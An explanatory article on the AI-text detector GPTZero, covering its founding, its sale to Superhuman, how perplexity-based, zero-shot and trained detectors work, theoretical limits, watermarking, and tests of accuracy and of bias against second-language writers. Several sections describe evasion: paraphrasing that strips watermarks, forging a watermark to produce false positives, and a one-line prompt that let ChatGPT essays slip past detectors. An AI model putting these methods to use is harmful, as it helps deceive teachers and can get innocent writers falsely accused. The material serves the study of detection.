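# GPTZero and the Reliability of AI-Text Detection

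## How GPTZero began, grew and was sold

GPTZero is a New York company that sells an AI-text detector, which is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Edward Tian put the first version online on 3 January 2023, while he was a student at Princeton, and built a business on it with Alex Cui, a friend from high school. In June 2026 Superhuman, the writing-software company formerly named Grammarly, agreed to buy GPTZero. The detector first became popular with teachers and students, and publishers, recruiters and compliance departments began using it later. Many of these customers use it to make decisions about people, and a wrong result can lead to a student being charged with cheating on an essay she wrote herself.

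A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It writes by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a browser could type an instruction to such a model and get a story, an email or a school essay within seconds. Schools had plagiarism software, but it looks for passages that match existing documents, and a newly generated essay usually isn't copied from one. Teachers who suspected a student of using ChatGPT had to rely mostly on how the writing sounded to them.

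### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a human text that a detector labels as AI, and a false negative is an AI text that it labels as human. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector labels as AI. Recall is the share of AI texts that it correctly labels as AI, which equals one minus the false-negative rate.

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 900 written by students and 100 by a language model. The detector flags 9 of the students' essays and 80 of the model's, so its false-positive rate is 1% (9 of 900), its recall is 80%, and its false-negative rate is 20%. The detector gives each text a score and labels it AI if the score is above a threshold. If the school raises the threshold, the detector might wrongly flag only 3 students' essays, but it might then catch only 60 of the AI essays. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the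 other, and only a better detector reduces both. A low false-positive rate means little on its own, because a detector that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero.

### A winter-break project

Tian, who was 22, was majoring in computer science and minoring in journalism. He had spent about two years studying GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, according to CTV News' *Teachers are lining up for a ChatGPT detector created by this 22-year-old* (2023). He told the South China Morning Post that he wrote GPTZero over three days in a Toronto café during the New Year holiday (*Who is Edward Tian?*, January 2023). The first version scored a text by its perplexity and burstiness, which are roughly how predictable its wording is and how much that predictability varies between sentences.

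He put the program on a free page at Streamlit, a hosting service for small web applications. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *'We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet'* that within a week 30,000 people had tried it and the site had crashed. National radio had covered the story by 9 January. Michigan Public's *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote* (2023) includes a screenshot of one trial, in which ChatGPT had been asked for an essay on the ethics of AI plagiarism "that could pass a ChatGPT detector ...". GPTZero detected the essay, though one success proves very little. GPTZero had 80,000 users by the time of the South China Morning Post interview.

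Cui was then finishing a master's degree at the University of Toronto, where he worked on self-driving vehicles. As an undergraduate in 2017, he had helped build Open Mind, a browser extension that showed readers of "fake news" opposing views. The extension got him onto national television, but the team took so long to build a larger product that people lost interest. Cui told Lichtenberg that when Tian's site became popular, his thought was to "drop everything, launch something". He became chief technology officer.

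On 15 January the group released GPTZeroX, which highlighted the sentences it classified as AI-written, and in February the group launched an API that let other companies' software send texts to the detector, as The Daily Princetonian reported later that year.

### OpenAI tries, and gives up

OpenAI released a free detector, the AI Text Classifier, on 31 January 2023, four weeks after Tian released his. The company built it by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of texts on the same topic, one written by a person and one by a model. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports a recall of 26% and a false-positive rate of 9% on a "challenge set" of English texts. In the school with 1,000 essays, those rates would mean 26 AI essays caught and 81 honest students flagged, so about three in four flags would be wrong. A challenge set is presumably harder than ordinary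 homework, so these figures probably overstate the errors. OpenAI had adjusted the public version's threshold to keep false positives low.

OpenAI called the classifier "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters, advised against using it on languages other than English, and warned that it could be extremely confident and wrong about texts unlike those in its training data. It also pointed out that some texts are impossible for any classifier to sort, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever types it. People could also edit AI text to escape detection. OpenAI could retrain the classifier on such edited texts, but it did not know whether detection would have an advantage in the long run.

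On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew the tool "due to its low rate of accuracy". It announced this in a note added to the original post, "with little fanfare", according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns*. The company said it would instead look into provenance techniques, which are ways to establish where a text came from.

When OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023, GPTZero and its rivals lost a free competitor with the best-known name in the business. The withdrawal also undercut the hope that a model's maker could easily recognise its output. OpenAI could generate as much ChatGPT text for training as it liked, yet it did not produce a classifier it was willing to keep online. The failure of one early classifier does not show that nobody could do better, but it left the independent companies with more to prove. Schools that still wanted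 a detector had to buy one from a firm with less access to the models than OpenAI had.

### Money and users

GPTZero raised about $3.5 million in 2023 in a seed round, a start-up's first substantial outside funding, according to *Finding ChatGPT*, a University of Toronto profile of Cui. The profile also says that the university discouraged its own teachers from using any AI detector. GPTZero raised another $10 million in a Series A round in 2024. BetaKit's *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero* calls that round "preemptive", a term for money that investors offer before a company seeks it. *Superhuman buys GPTZero* (Dina, 2026) lists Uncork Capital, Footwork, Alt Capital and Neo among GPTZero's backers.

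GPTZero had four million users in 2024, more than 19 million by June 2026 and more than 20 million that October. The last two figures count registered accounts rather than active users. An outside firm's report, Sacra's *$16M/year Norton AntiVirus for AI text*, estimated annual recurring revenue (what current subscriptions would bring in over a year) at $6.8 million at the end of 2024 and $16 million by April 2025. Revenue rarely more than doubles in four months, so these estimates are uncertain. Tian himself reported $30 million in June 2026, or about $1.50 a year per registered account. Sacra listed the plans at $15 to $24 a month, so the great majority of users evidently pay nothing.

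GPTZero's competitors differ mostly in whom they sell to. Turnitin, long established in plagiarism checking, sells to schools and universities, which routinely run student submissions through it. In January 2023 Tian was already receiving proposals to work with it. Originality.ai sells to website owners and content agencies that want to check freelancers' articles before paying for them. Copyleaks also started in plagiarism checking and sells to both businesses and schools. Pangram is newer and has made its name among journalists, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future* notes. Since July 2026, readers of the newsletter platform Substack have been able to use it to check any post or comment of more than 100 words. Centers (2026), in *Can you trust a machine to decide if a human wrote this?*, thought this feature might be "the worst possible solution" to a real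 problem. Pangram is also starting to compete with Turnitin. Sharkey (2026), in *AI Detectors in College Classrooms*, describes colleges connecting both products to Canvas, the software many students use to submit their work.

GPTZero's first users were individual teachers, and its use then spread more widely. By 2026 subscribers could also check for citations made up by a language model, record how a document was typed, and use AI Vision, which marks AI text in a social-media feed as the user scrolls.

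### The sale to Superhuman

Superhuman announced on 23 June 2026 that it had "agreed to acquire" GPTZero and that customers could continue to buy the detector as a separate product. The companies did not disclose the price, and neither of the two figures that have circulated is a purchase price. PitchBook, a financial data company, valued GPTZero at more than $88 million. An unnamed source told Lichtenberg that the deal represented at least a tenfold return on the $13.5 million GPTZero had raised, which would be at least $135 million.

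Superhuman's purchase of GPTZero has almost certainly closed, though none of the reports cited here gives a completion date. Early accounts differed. Some journalists wrote on the first day as if the deal were complete, including Washenko (2026) in *Superhuman has acquired AI authenticity service GPTZero*, while GPTZero titled its own post "GPTZero plans to join Superhuman". By October, Tian and Cui were leading an "authenticity" team inside Superhuman, which founders would not normally do before the sale of their company closed. In December, AlleyWatch's *Superhuman Acquires Hoop, the AI Task Manager Built by Trello’s Early Executives* (2026) listed GPTZero among the companies Superhuman had "recently acquired".

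Both companies justified the deal by the amount of AI text now in circulation. Superhuman said that half of the articles published on the internet are primarily AI-generated. GPTZero described this as half of all "content on the internet", a much broader claim. BetaKit found a figure of 16% on the tracking website that GPTZero runs. Superhuman also cited a finding, from the same research as the 50% figure, that people still write 86% of the articles that surface in Google Search. The demand for detection may be real at any of these levels, but readers encounter far less AI text than the 50% figure suggests.

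### What Tian wants detection to be

Tian has never opposed AI writing as such. In February 2023, a month after he released his detector, he told CTV News that ChatGPT was "an incredibly cool innovation" and also "like opening a Pandora's Box". In a Toronto Life interview the same month, *These technologies are brilliant, but we need safeguards against them*, he said he used ChatGPT himself to get started and to generate ideas. He thought it could not check facts, interview people or find a compelling story. Later in 2023 he told The Daily Princetonian that the aim was "the writing platform of the future", for people who write with some AI involvement or none. He also told the paper that the company was "very conservative on the false positive side" and had tuned its model to be 99% accurate on a test dataset. That figure does not show how many of the errors were honest writers wrongly flagged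 and how many were AI text missed.

By October 2026 he was calling detection an "initial response" and a sort of "band-aid" for larger questions about writing. He traced this view to John McPhee, the *New Yorker* writer who taught him at Princeton and insisted that writing happens in the second and third drafts. On that view, a record of the drafting would be more useful than a verdict on the finished text. Cui has moved in a similar direction. In *GPTZero founder*, Cui wrote in 2026 about a Harvard professor who had used AI to condense a newspaper column, and said the "more egregious problem" was the false claims that models invent.

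The founders also say that they do not want to be "a policeman of the Internet", a line Lichtenberg used as a title. This is hard to reconcile with everything they sell. AI Vision labels the posts of strangers who have not asked for it. The founders could reply that readers choose to switch it on and that a label punishes nobody. That seems fair for a social-media feed, but it is much less convincing for an essay, where the person reading the score also gives the grade.

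### A writing aid that owns a detector

The obvious objection to the sale is that Superhuman's best-known product, Grammarly, helps people write with AI, while GPTZero detects AI-written text. Washenko called the sale an "odd-seeming move" and Dina called it a "neat irony". If GPTZero flags text that a customer has polished with Grammarly, Grammarly becomes less attractive, so Superhuman has a reason to want those flags to stop. Putting the two in one application also lets a writer generate a draft, test it, and revise until the score drops. Superhuman's own record on authenticity is also blemished by a class-action lawsuit, filed earlier in 2026, over a feature that generated editing suggestions modelled on well-known authors and academics without their consent.

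The companies answer that writers and readers want the same thing. Superhuman argues that people who use AI honestly need a way to show which parts of their work are their own, and that a tool running while they write can provide it. Grammarly already had a feature that records what a user typed, pasted or generated. GPTZero says the purchase brings it money, expertise and access to email inboxes, where its users had long asked for detection. It also says that "nothing changes" for users day to day. The founders liked Superhuman's promise to act as a "trampoline" for the smaller firm.

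Superhuman also had its own detector before the deal, and it says that "two AI detectors are better than one" because each was trained on different data. Whether that is true depends on how the results are combined. If two detectors each have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and their mistakes are independent, flagging a text when either detector flags it raises recall to 96% but nearly doubles the false-positive rate, to about 2%. Flagging a text only when both do cuts the false-positive rate to 0.01% but lowers recall to 64%. In practice the gain will be smaller because the mistakes will not be independent: both detectors may well misclassify human writing that is plain and predictable.

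The argument for recording the writing process is the stronger part of the answer and fits what Tian had been saying since 2023, but it does not address the conflict of interest. To address that, Superhuman would have to let outsiders regularly test GPTZero on text written with Superhuman's own tools, and publish the recall and false-positive rate whatever the results.

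## How the detector works and what text alone can show

According to GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, the company replaced the perplexity and burstiness scores of Tian's first version with a trained classifier in autumn 2023. A trained classifier is a program that learns from many labelled examples to distinguish human writing from AI writing. Both methods use only the finished text, and computer scientists have disagreed since 2023 about how much a finished text can show.

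### Perplexity and burstiness

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how poorly those probabilities predict the tokens that actually follow. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their logarithms average about −1.04, and exp(1.04) is about 2.8. The model predicted this text about as well as if there had been 2.8 equally likely tokens at every step.

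Tian's *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* gives the example "Hi there, I am an AI", which a model would most likely continue with "assistant". That ending has low perplexity, while "potato" would have high perplexity. Models write by picking likely tokens, so their text tends to have low perplexity. GPTZero told users that text with a perplexity above 85 was more likely than not written by a human, but added that there is no absolute scale.

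Burstiness is the standard deviation of the perplexities of a text's sentences. A passage whose four sentences have perplexities of 12, 45, 20 and 83 has a burstiness of about 27.6. One with 14, 17, 15 and 18 has a burstiness of about 1.6, and the early GPTZero would have treated it as more typical of AI. Tian said this was because short-term memory discourages people from writing similar things twice, whereas a model applies the same rule to every word.

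Low values of both statistics therefore pointed to AI. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2023) wrongly write in *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* that GPTZero labelled a text AI if its perplexity was high. The mistake may come from their perplexity formula, which lacks the minus sign and so would give predictable text a high score.

Perplexity can mislead because people write predictable text too. A passage that appears many times in the scoring model's training data, such as the US Constitution, gets a low perplexity, and so does the plain prose of many people writing in a second language. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) describe the reverse failure, which they call "the capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words of the answer are unsurprising given the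 request, but without the request, which a detector doesn't have, the answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text.

### Scoring against a baseline

Later researchers still scored texts with a language model's probabilities, but they compared each score with the score expected for that text. Their detectors are zero-shot, meaning they are not trained on labelled human and AI texts.

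*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares how probable a text is under a language model with how probable slightly altered copies of it are. A second model makes around 100 copies, each time blanking out about 15% of the words and filling the gaps. AI text usually becomes less probable when words change, because the model that wrote it had already picked likely ones, whereas human text may become more or less probable. On fake news articles generated by the model GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

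Scoring a hundred copies is slow, so *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) leaves the text as it is and compares each token with others the model could have produced at the same point. All the probabilities needed come from a single pass through the model. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the text is more probable than those alternatives. In the paper's data, it was around 3 for AI text and close to 0 for human text. Fast-DetectGPT ran about 340 times faster than DetectGPT and detected 80% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

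Hans and colleagues designed their detector, Binoculars, to solve the capybara problem. It uses two closely related language models. Its score is the logarithm of the text's perplexity under the first model, divided by a similar measure of how unlikely the second model's predictions are under the first. A strange subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low unless the wording is also strange for a machine. The capybara text scored 0.73, and Binoculars labels a text as AI if it scores below 0.901.

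All of these methods need a model whose probabilities resemble those of the model that wrote the text. OpenAI did not let outsiders read ChatGPT's probabilities, so researchers had to score its texts with an open model. This substitution can make detection less accurate. When Bao and colleagues had DetectGPT score GPT-2's writing with a different open model, its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.85. The problem presumably gets worse as the scoring model ages, because a model from 2023 may give low probabilities to words that a newer chatbot uses all the time. In *GPTZero* (2026), Adam, Cui and colleagues found that Binoculars caught under 2% of peer reviews written by models from late 2025, though they were testing a competitor to their own product. *Glimpse* (2024) partly solves the problem by estimating the probabilities that a closed model's maker does not disclose, so that Fast-DetectGPT can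 use the closed model itself.

### The trained classifier

The paper by Adam and colleagues, which Cui and Tian co-wrote, is GPTZero's fullest public account of its current approach. The company's training database holds about 28.5 million documents, including 16 million news articles, 8 million general web articles, 2.8 million encyclopedia entries and 1.25 million academic texts. Only 234,000 are essays, under 1% of the total, although a wrong verdict on an essay can do serious harm. The company can give some kinds of text more weight in training, so the classifier may learn more from essays than this share suggests. GPTZero collects public datasets of human and AI writing and generates more AI texts with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

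A classifier learns whatever separates the human texts from the AI texts in its training data, including incidental differences in formatting. In one dataset of scientific papers, the human example is all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI example has normal capitals and spacing. A classifier could do well on such data without learning anything about style, so GPTZero's staff look for these differences and try to remove them before training.

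A detector's accuracy also depends on the prompts used to generate its training text. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on ChatGPT's answers to plainly worded questions, then tested it on answers to questions that ended with "Explain like I am five". Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was only 0.64. When the training and test sets were swapped, the score was 0.89. GPTZero says it uses a variety of prompts but keeps them secret, so outsiders can't judge how varied they are.

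GPTZero also trains the classifier on AI text altered to evade detection. Some of these texts come from humanizers, tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Others come from a model that alternately paraphrases a text and translates it, through as many as four languages. The company also attacks the classifier using knowledge of its internal workings, finding the words that contribute most to an AI verdict and replacing them.

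#### What the classes mean

The classifier sorts documents into Human, AI and Mixed. The AI class has three subclasses: Pure AI, AI Paraphrased (AI text that a model has reworded) and Polished (human text that a model has improved). To create examples of Polished text, GPTZero had models edit human documents and kept the results that had changed enough, but not too much. One of the prompts was "Improve the spelling and grammar in this text".

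This scheme counts Polished text as AI text, so a student who writes her own essay and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar may get a top-level verdict of AI. Her teacher would have to look at the subclass to learn that she wrote the original. GPTZero chose what to count as AI writing, and a more accurate classifier would not settle whether that choice is right.

The Mixed class lets the detector distinguish a text that is partly AI from one whose source is unclear. With only two classes, a score of 50% AI could mean that half the text is certainly AI, or that there is a 50% chance all of it is. With three classes, probabilities of 2% Human, 3% AI and 95% Mixed indicate a text that almost certainly contains both kinds of writing, while 49% Human, 49% AI and 2% Mixed indicate a text that probably has a single source, which the classifier cannot identify. Neither set of probabilities gives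 the proportion of AI text in the document. For that, a reader has to look at the scores for individual sentences.

#### Documents, sentences and the final verdict

GPTZero trains one classifier to score documents and sentences together. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a single number, the loss:

L = L_d + αL_s.

L_d measures the errors on whole documents and L_s the errors on sentences, while α sets how much the sentence errors count. Both losses use the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 for the correct answer adds about 0.1 to the loss and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Sentences can only be labeled human or AI, because Adam and colleagues found no well-defined criterion for a mixed sentence. A separate feature, Deep Scan, estimates how much each sentence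 affected the verdict on the document, not how likely the sentence is to be AI.

Before it shows the result, GPTZero changes low-confidence AI and Mixed verdicts to Human. Adam and colleagues reason that most users never set their own threshold and that a false accusation can harm a writer. On 27,000 internal test documents, this remapping barely reduced the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.074 to 0.070. It mainly helps by preventing false positives, but it also increases false negatives, which GPTZero describes as "less-harmful". The remapping also makes a Human verdict hard to interpret. The verdict may mean that the text has the marks of human writing, or only that the evidence of AI was too weak to report, so a student accused of using AI can't rely on it as proof that she wrote the text herself.

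GPTZero does not disclose its classifier's architecture or settings, its generation prompts, or the share of paraphrased texts in its training data. The paper does not give the exact remapping rule either. Outsiders can test the detector by sending it texts, but they can't see why it made an error or rebuild the system. The paper tested version 4.1b, and the company has since released version 5.0, so some details may be out of date.

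A trained classifier also has to keep up with new models, though its performance may drop only slightly on a new one. Napier reports in *GPTZero performance on Claude Sonnet 4.5* that GPTZero caught over 97% of that model's texts on the day the model was released, before training on any of them, at a false-positive rate of 1%. GPTZero caught 95% of GPT-5's texts at first and over 99% after training. These are the company's own tests, but they suggest that texts from different makers' chatbots have a lot in common.

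### The limit on any detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. They treat human writing as one probability distribution over all possible texts and a model's output as another. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

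The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Applying this limit at every threshold gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 0.68 (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02). The limit on recall is more useful to a school. With the same TV and a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of AI essays. Catching 90% of them would require a TV of at least 0.89.

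The theorem assumes very little about the two distributions, but the pessimistic conclusion also requires the total variation distance between them to shrink as models improve, and there is little evidence that it does. Sadasivan and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial text and found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution. For real text, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups from GPT-2 with sequences from web pages. The distance fell as the GPT-2 models grew. But replacing every token with one of five labels discards most of what a detector could use, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

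*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) bases the same conclusion on the aim of training, which is to make a model's output as close as possible to human text. That is roughly the aim of the first stage, but companies then train their chatbots further to give answers that people rate highly, which need not resemble ordinary human writing. Mitchell and colleagues raise this point against Sadasivan and colleagues, and add that DetectGPT still worked well on the largest models they could test.

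A detector's success also shows that TV is large for the texts it was tested on. Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which would be impossible if TV were much below 0.9. TV could fall, especially if someone trains a model to imitate a particular group of writers, but the theorem is no reason to think that detection has already failed.

### More text, more evidence

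Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the inequality but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. One toss is weak evidence about whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time, but several hundred tosses will usually show which it is. Small differences between human and AI sentences add up in the same way. The number of samples a detector needs grows with 1/TV², where TV is now the distance for a single sample.

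Their proof shows that (1/TV²) ln(2/(1 − AUROC)) samples are enough to reach a given AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.95, that comes to 93 samples if TV is 0.2 and 369 if TV is 0.1. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two texts from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still did better on longer texts than on shorter ones.

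The basic result assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same source. Sentences in an essay are not independent, since they share a subject and a style. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent sentences, which requires more sentences the more closely they are related. An essay that a student wrote partly with a chatbot breaks the single-source assumption. The formula also describes the best possible detector, which would use the exact distributions of both kinds of text, while GPTZero has to estimate the difference between them from examples.

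These two results are compatible, and the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) treats the second as an extension of the first. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound applies to whatever the detector receives at once. If that is a whole essay, TV is the distance between whole essays, which can be much larger than the distance between sentences. In practice, detection depends on how much text is available from a single source. A social-media company can collect thousands of posts from a suspected bot account, but a teacher often has one essay of a few dozen sentences, so the optimistic result helps her much less.

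### Marks that the maker adds

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's maker puts into its output to recognise the text later. In a well-known scheme, each token determines a random-looking division of the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list for the next token, and the model favours green tokens. Someone who knows the lists can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a person who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token text, give or take 7. A text with 140 is very unlikely to be human.

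The watermark creates a difference between the model's text and human text that can remain even as the model's writing becomes more human. It increases the total variation distance (TV) between the two, so the detector needs less text. In a test on news articles, this scheme had a recall of 99.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

GPTZero can't check for a watermark, a secret pattern in a model's text, unless the model's maker shares the key or provides a way to check texts. Nearly every major model would also need a watermark, since users could otherwise switch to one without it. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

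The pattern also has to survive rewriting. Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased watermarked passages of about 300 tokens with another model, and the share detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters thought about 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well. The researchers also forged the watermark. They queried a small watermarked model a million times, worked out which tokens it favoured after 181 common words, and used the lists to write sentences by hand that the detector classified as AI-generated. Someone who wanted to frame a writer or embarrass a company could therefore cause false positives deliberately.

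Another approach is to attach provenance metadata to a file. C2PA, a technical standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, does this with a signed record of where the content came from and how it has changed. This suits photographs, which people usually share as files. But a student who copies a chatbot's answer into an essay ordinarily copies only the words, not the record. A missing record doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote the text, because most human writing has never had one.

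Google reported in 2024 that it had used a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot. OpenAI said the same year that it had developed a text watermark and was still considering it, and that rewording the text with another model could defeat the watermark. Both companies may have changed their practice since.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. The EU rule exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, so a student's own essay could go unmarked after a chatbot corrects its grammar, and GPTZero could still classify it as AI.

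## Controlled tests of accuracy and bias

Most text pasted into GPTZero carries no watermark it can read, so the result depends on how well the detector handles ordinary prose. Researchers measure this by giving it texts whose origin they know and counting the mistakes. GPTZero and its competitors change their models often, so each test applies only to the version tested. The results from 2023 apply to a method that GPTZero has since dropped.

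### The first tests

In 2023 Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detectors for *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, and none reached 80% accuracy. GPTZero had the highest false-positive rate, flagging 9 of 18 texts (50%). People had written six of those nine in another language and software had translated them into English, so they are hard to classify as either human or AI. The other three were untranslated human writing, and none of the other 13 tools flagged any text of that kind. With only nine texts of each kind, the percentages are very rough, but GPTZero clearly flagged human writing more often than the other tools did.

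### Essays in a second language

The most influential early test concerned bias. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors, including GPTZero, accessing them all on 15 March 2023. They used 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and compared them with 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and all dated from 2020 or earlier.

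On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the eighth-graders' essays. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged the same 18. The paper's text reports averages, but *The Algorithm Grading Your Words*, a student's later analysis of the data, gives GPTZero's false-positive rate on the TOEFL essays as 51.6% (47 of 91). Originality.ai's rate was higher, at 75.8%.

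The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. James Zou, the paper's senior author, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that low perplexity caused the bias, because people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and sentence structures.

To test that explanation, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false-positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. When they asked it to simplify the word choices in the eighth-graders' essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

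The two experiments together make vocabulary the likelier cause of the second result. ChatGPT had rewritten those essays, so the detectors may have reacted to other features of ChatGPT's writing and not to the simpler words. But ChatGPT had rewritten the TOEFL essays too, and the detectors flagged those less often afterwards. The detectors of early 2023 also performed very badly in these tests, flagging the original TOEFL essays, which humans wrote, about five times as often as the versions ChatGPT had edited.

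Liang and colleagues also looked for the pattern in expert writing by measuring the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even after they controlled for review scores. The difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.03), and the researchers did not report how often detectors flagged these abstracts.

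The authors call their samples small, but chance alone can't explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for GPTZero's rate on the 91 essays runs from about 41% to 62%. A more serious problem is that the two groups differed in age, task and source as well as first language, and that essays from one Chinese forum can't represent all second-language writing. Most of the seven detectors were also built on GPT-2, which was outdated by then. GPTZero has since moved to a trained classifier, so the 51.6% should not be quoted as its current error rate.

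A trained classifier can also be biased if its human examples include too little writing by people still learning English. Pratama tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on academic abstracts (summarised in Education Research Report, 2025). Non-native authors again received more false positives, and the most accurate of the three tools had the strongest bias. This is a reason not to treat high overall accuracy as evidence of fairness. However, abstracts are short and formulaic, and the bias may be smaller on longer work.

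Pangram did better in two tests. Requarth's *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix* describes a study in Brussels in which Pangram flagged none of 40 master's theses that non-native English speakers had submitted before 2019. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Reagle ran 278 student answers from before ChatGPT's release through the same detector, which rated all of them human. Forty theses are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of several percent, but a rate near 61% would have been obvious. So the bias found in 2023 is not inherent to AI detection. These two tests don't show whether GPTZero has got rid of it.

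GPTZero's current categories also create a problem for second-language writers. Liang and colleagues warned that these writers might use AI tools to enrich their vocabulary and so avoid false flags. That would have worked in 2023, but GPTZero now labels such text Polished and counts it as AI. When Adam and colleagues tested the classifier on 4,631 polished texts, it labelled 90% as Polished, 5% as other AI text and 4% as human.

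### Tests on newer models

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (August 2025), Jabarian and Imas independently tested GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set.

Jabarian and Imas tested GPTZero through version 2 of its API. It flagged 0.71% of the 1,992 human passages, or about 14. It missed 0.2% of GPT-4.1's passages and 3% of Claude Opus 4's, with the other two models in between. When they chose the best threshold for each genre, GPTZero missed at most 5% of each model's passages in every genre, except for Gemini's restaurant reviews, where it missed 7%. These figures are far better than any from 2023.

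Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.71% of human passages, or about 14, at every fixed threshold they tried from 0.1 to 0.9. GPTZero gave nearly every passage a score close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those extremes changed almost nothing. When the researchers required a false-positive rate of 0.5% or less, GPTZero could avoid flagging those human passages only at a threshold so high that it caught no AI text. Pangram still caught more than 99% of AI text under the same limit. Jabarian and Imas used a single number from GPTZero's output, an average AI probability, and the three-way verdict that users see may be easier to adjust.

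Passage length also affected accuracy. Among passages of fewer than 50 words, GPTZero missed between 1% and 13% of the product reviews, depending on the model, and up to 20% of the restaurant reviews.

The six genres did not include student essays. The human passages also came from public datasets. GPTZero collects such datasets for training, and its competitors may too, so some of the detectors may have been trained on some of these passages. If so, the test would overstate those detectors' accuracy on new writing.

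In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested GPTZero's 11 May model. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of them as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19. GPTZero missed two of the 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a simple prompt. Epoch AI's description of GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness was several years out of date, but this does not affect its counts.

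Finding no false positives in 495 passages is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat more, because each author supplied five passages and the passages are therefore not fully independent. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, quotes a journal article from the same year in which GPTZero "showed a small false positive rate" on fully human papers, while Turnitin, Copyleaks and Pangram detected no AI text in them.

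### Text altered to escape detection

People who want to hide their use of AI rarely submit a chatbot's first draft. In a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, one extra instruction was enough to get most of ChatGPT's text past all seven detectors. They had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays, then told it to "elevate the provided text by employing literary language". The highest detection rate among the detectors fell from 100% to 13%. For scientific abstracts that ChatGPT wrote from 145 student project titles, a similar instruction lowered the highest rate from 68% to 28%.

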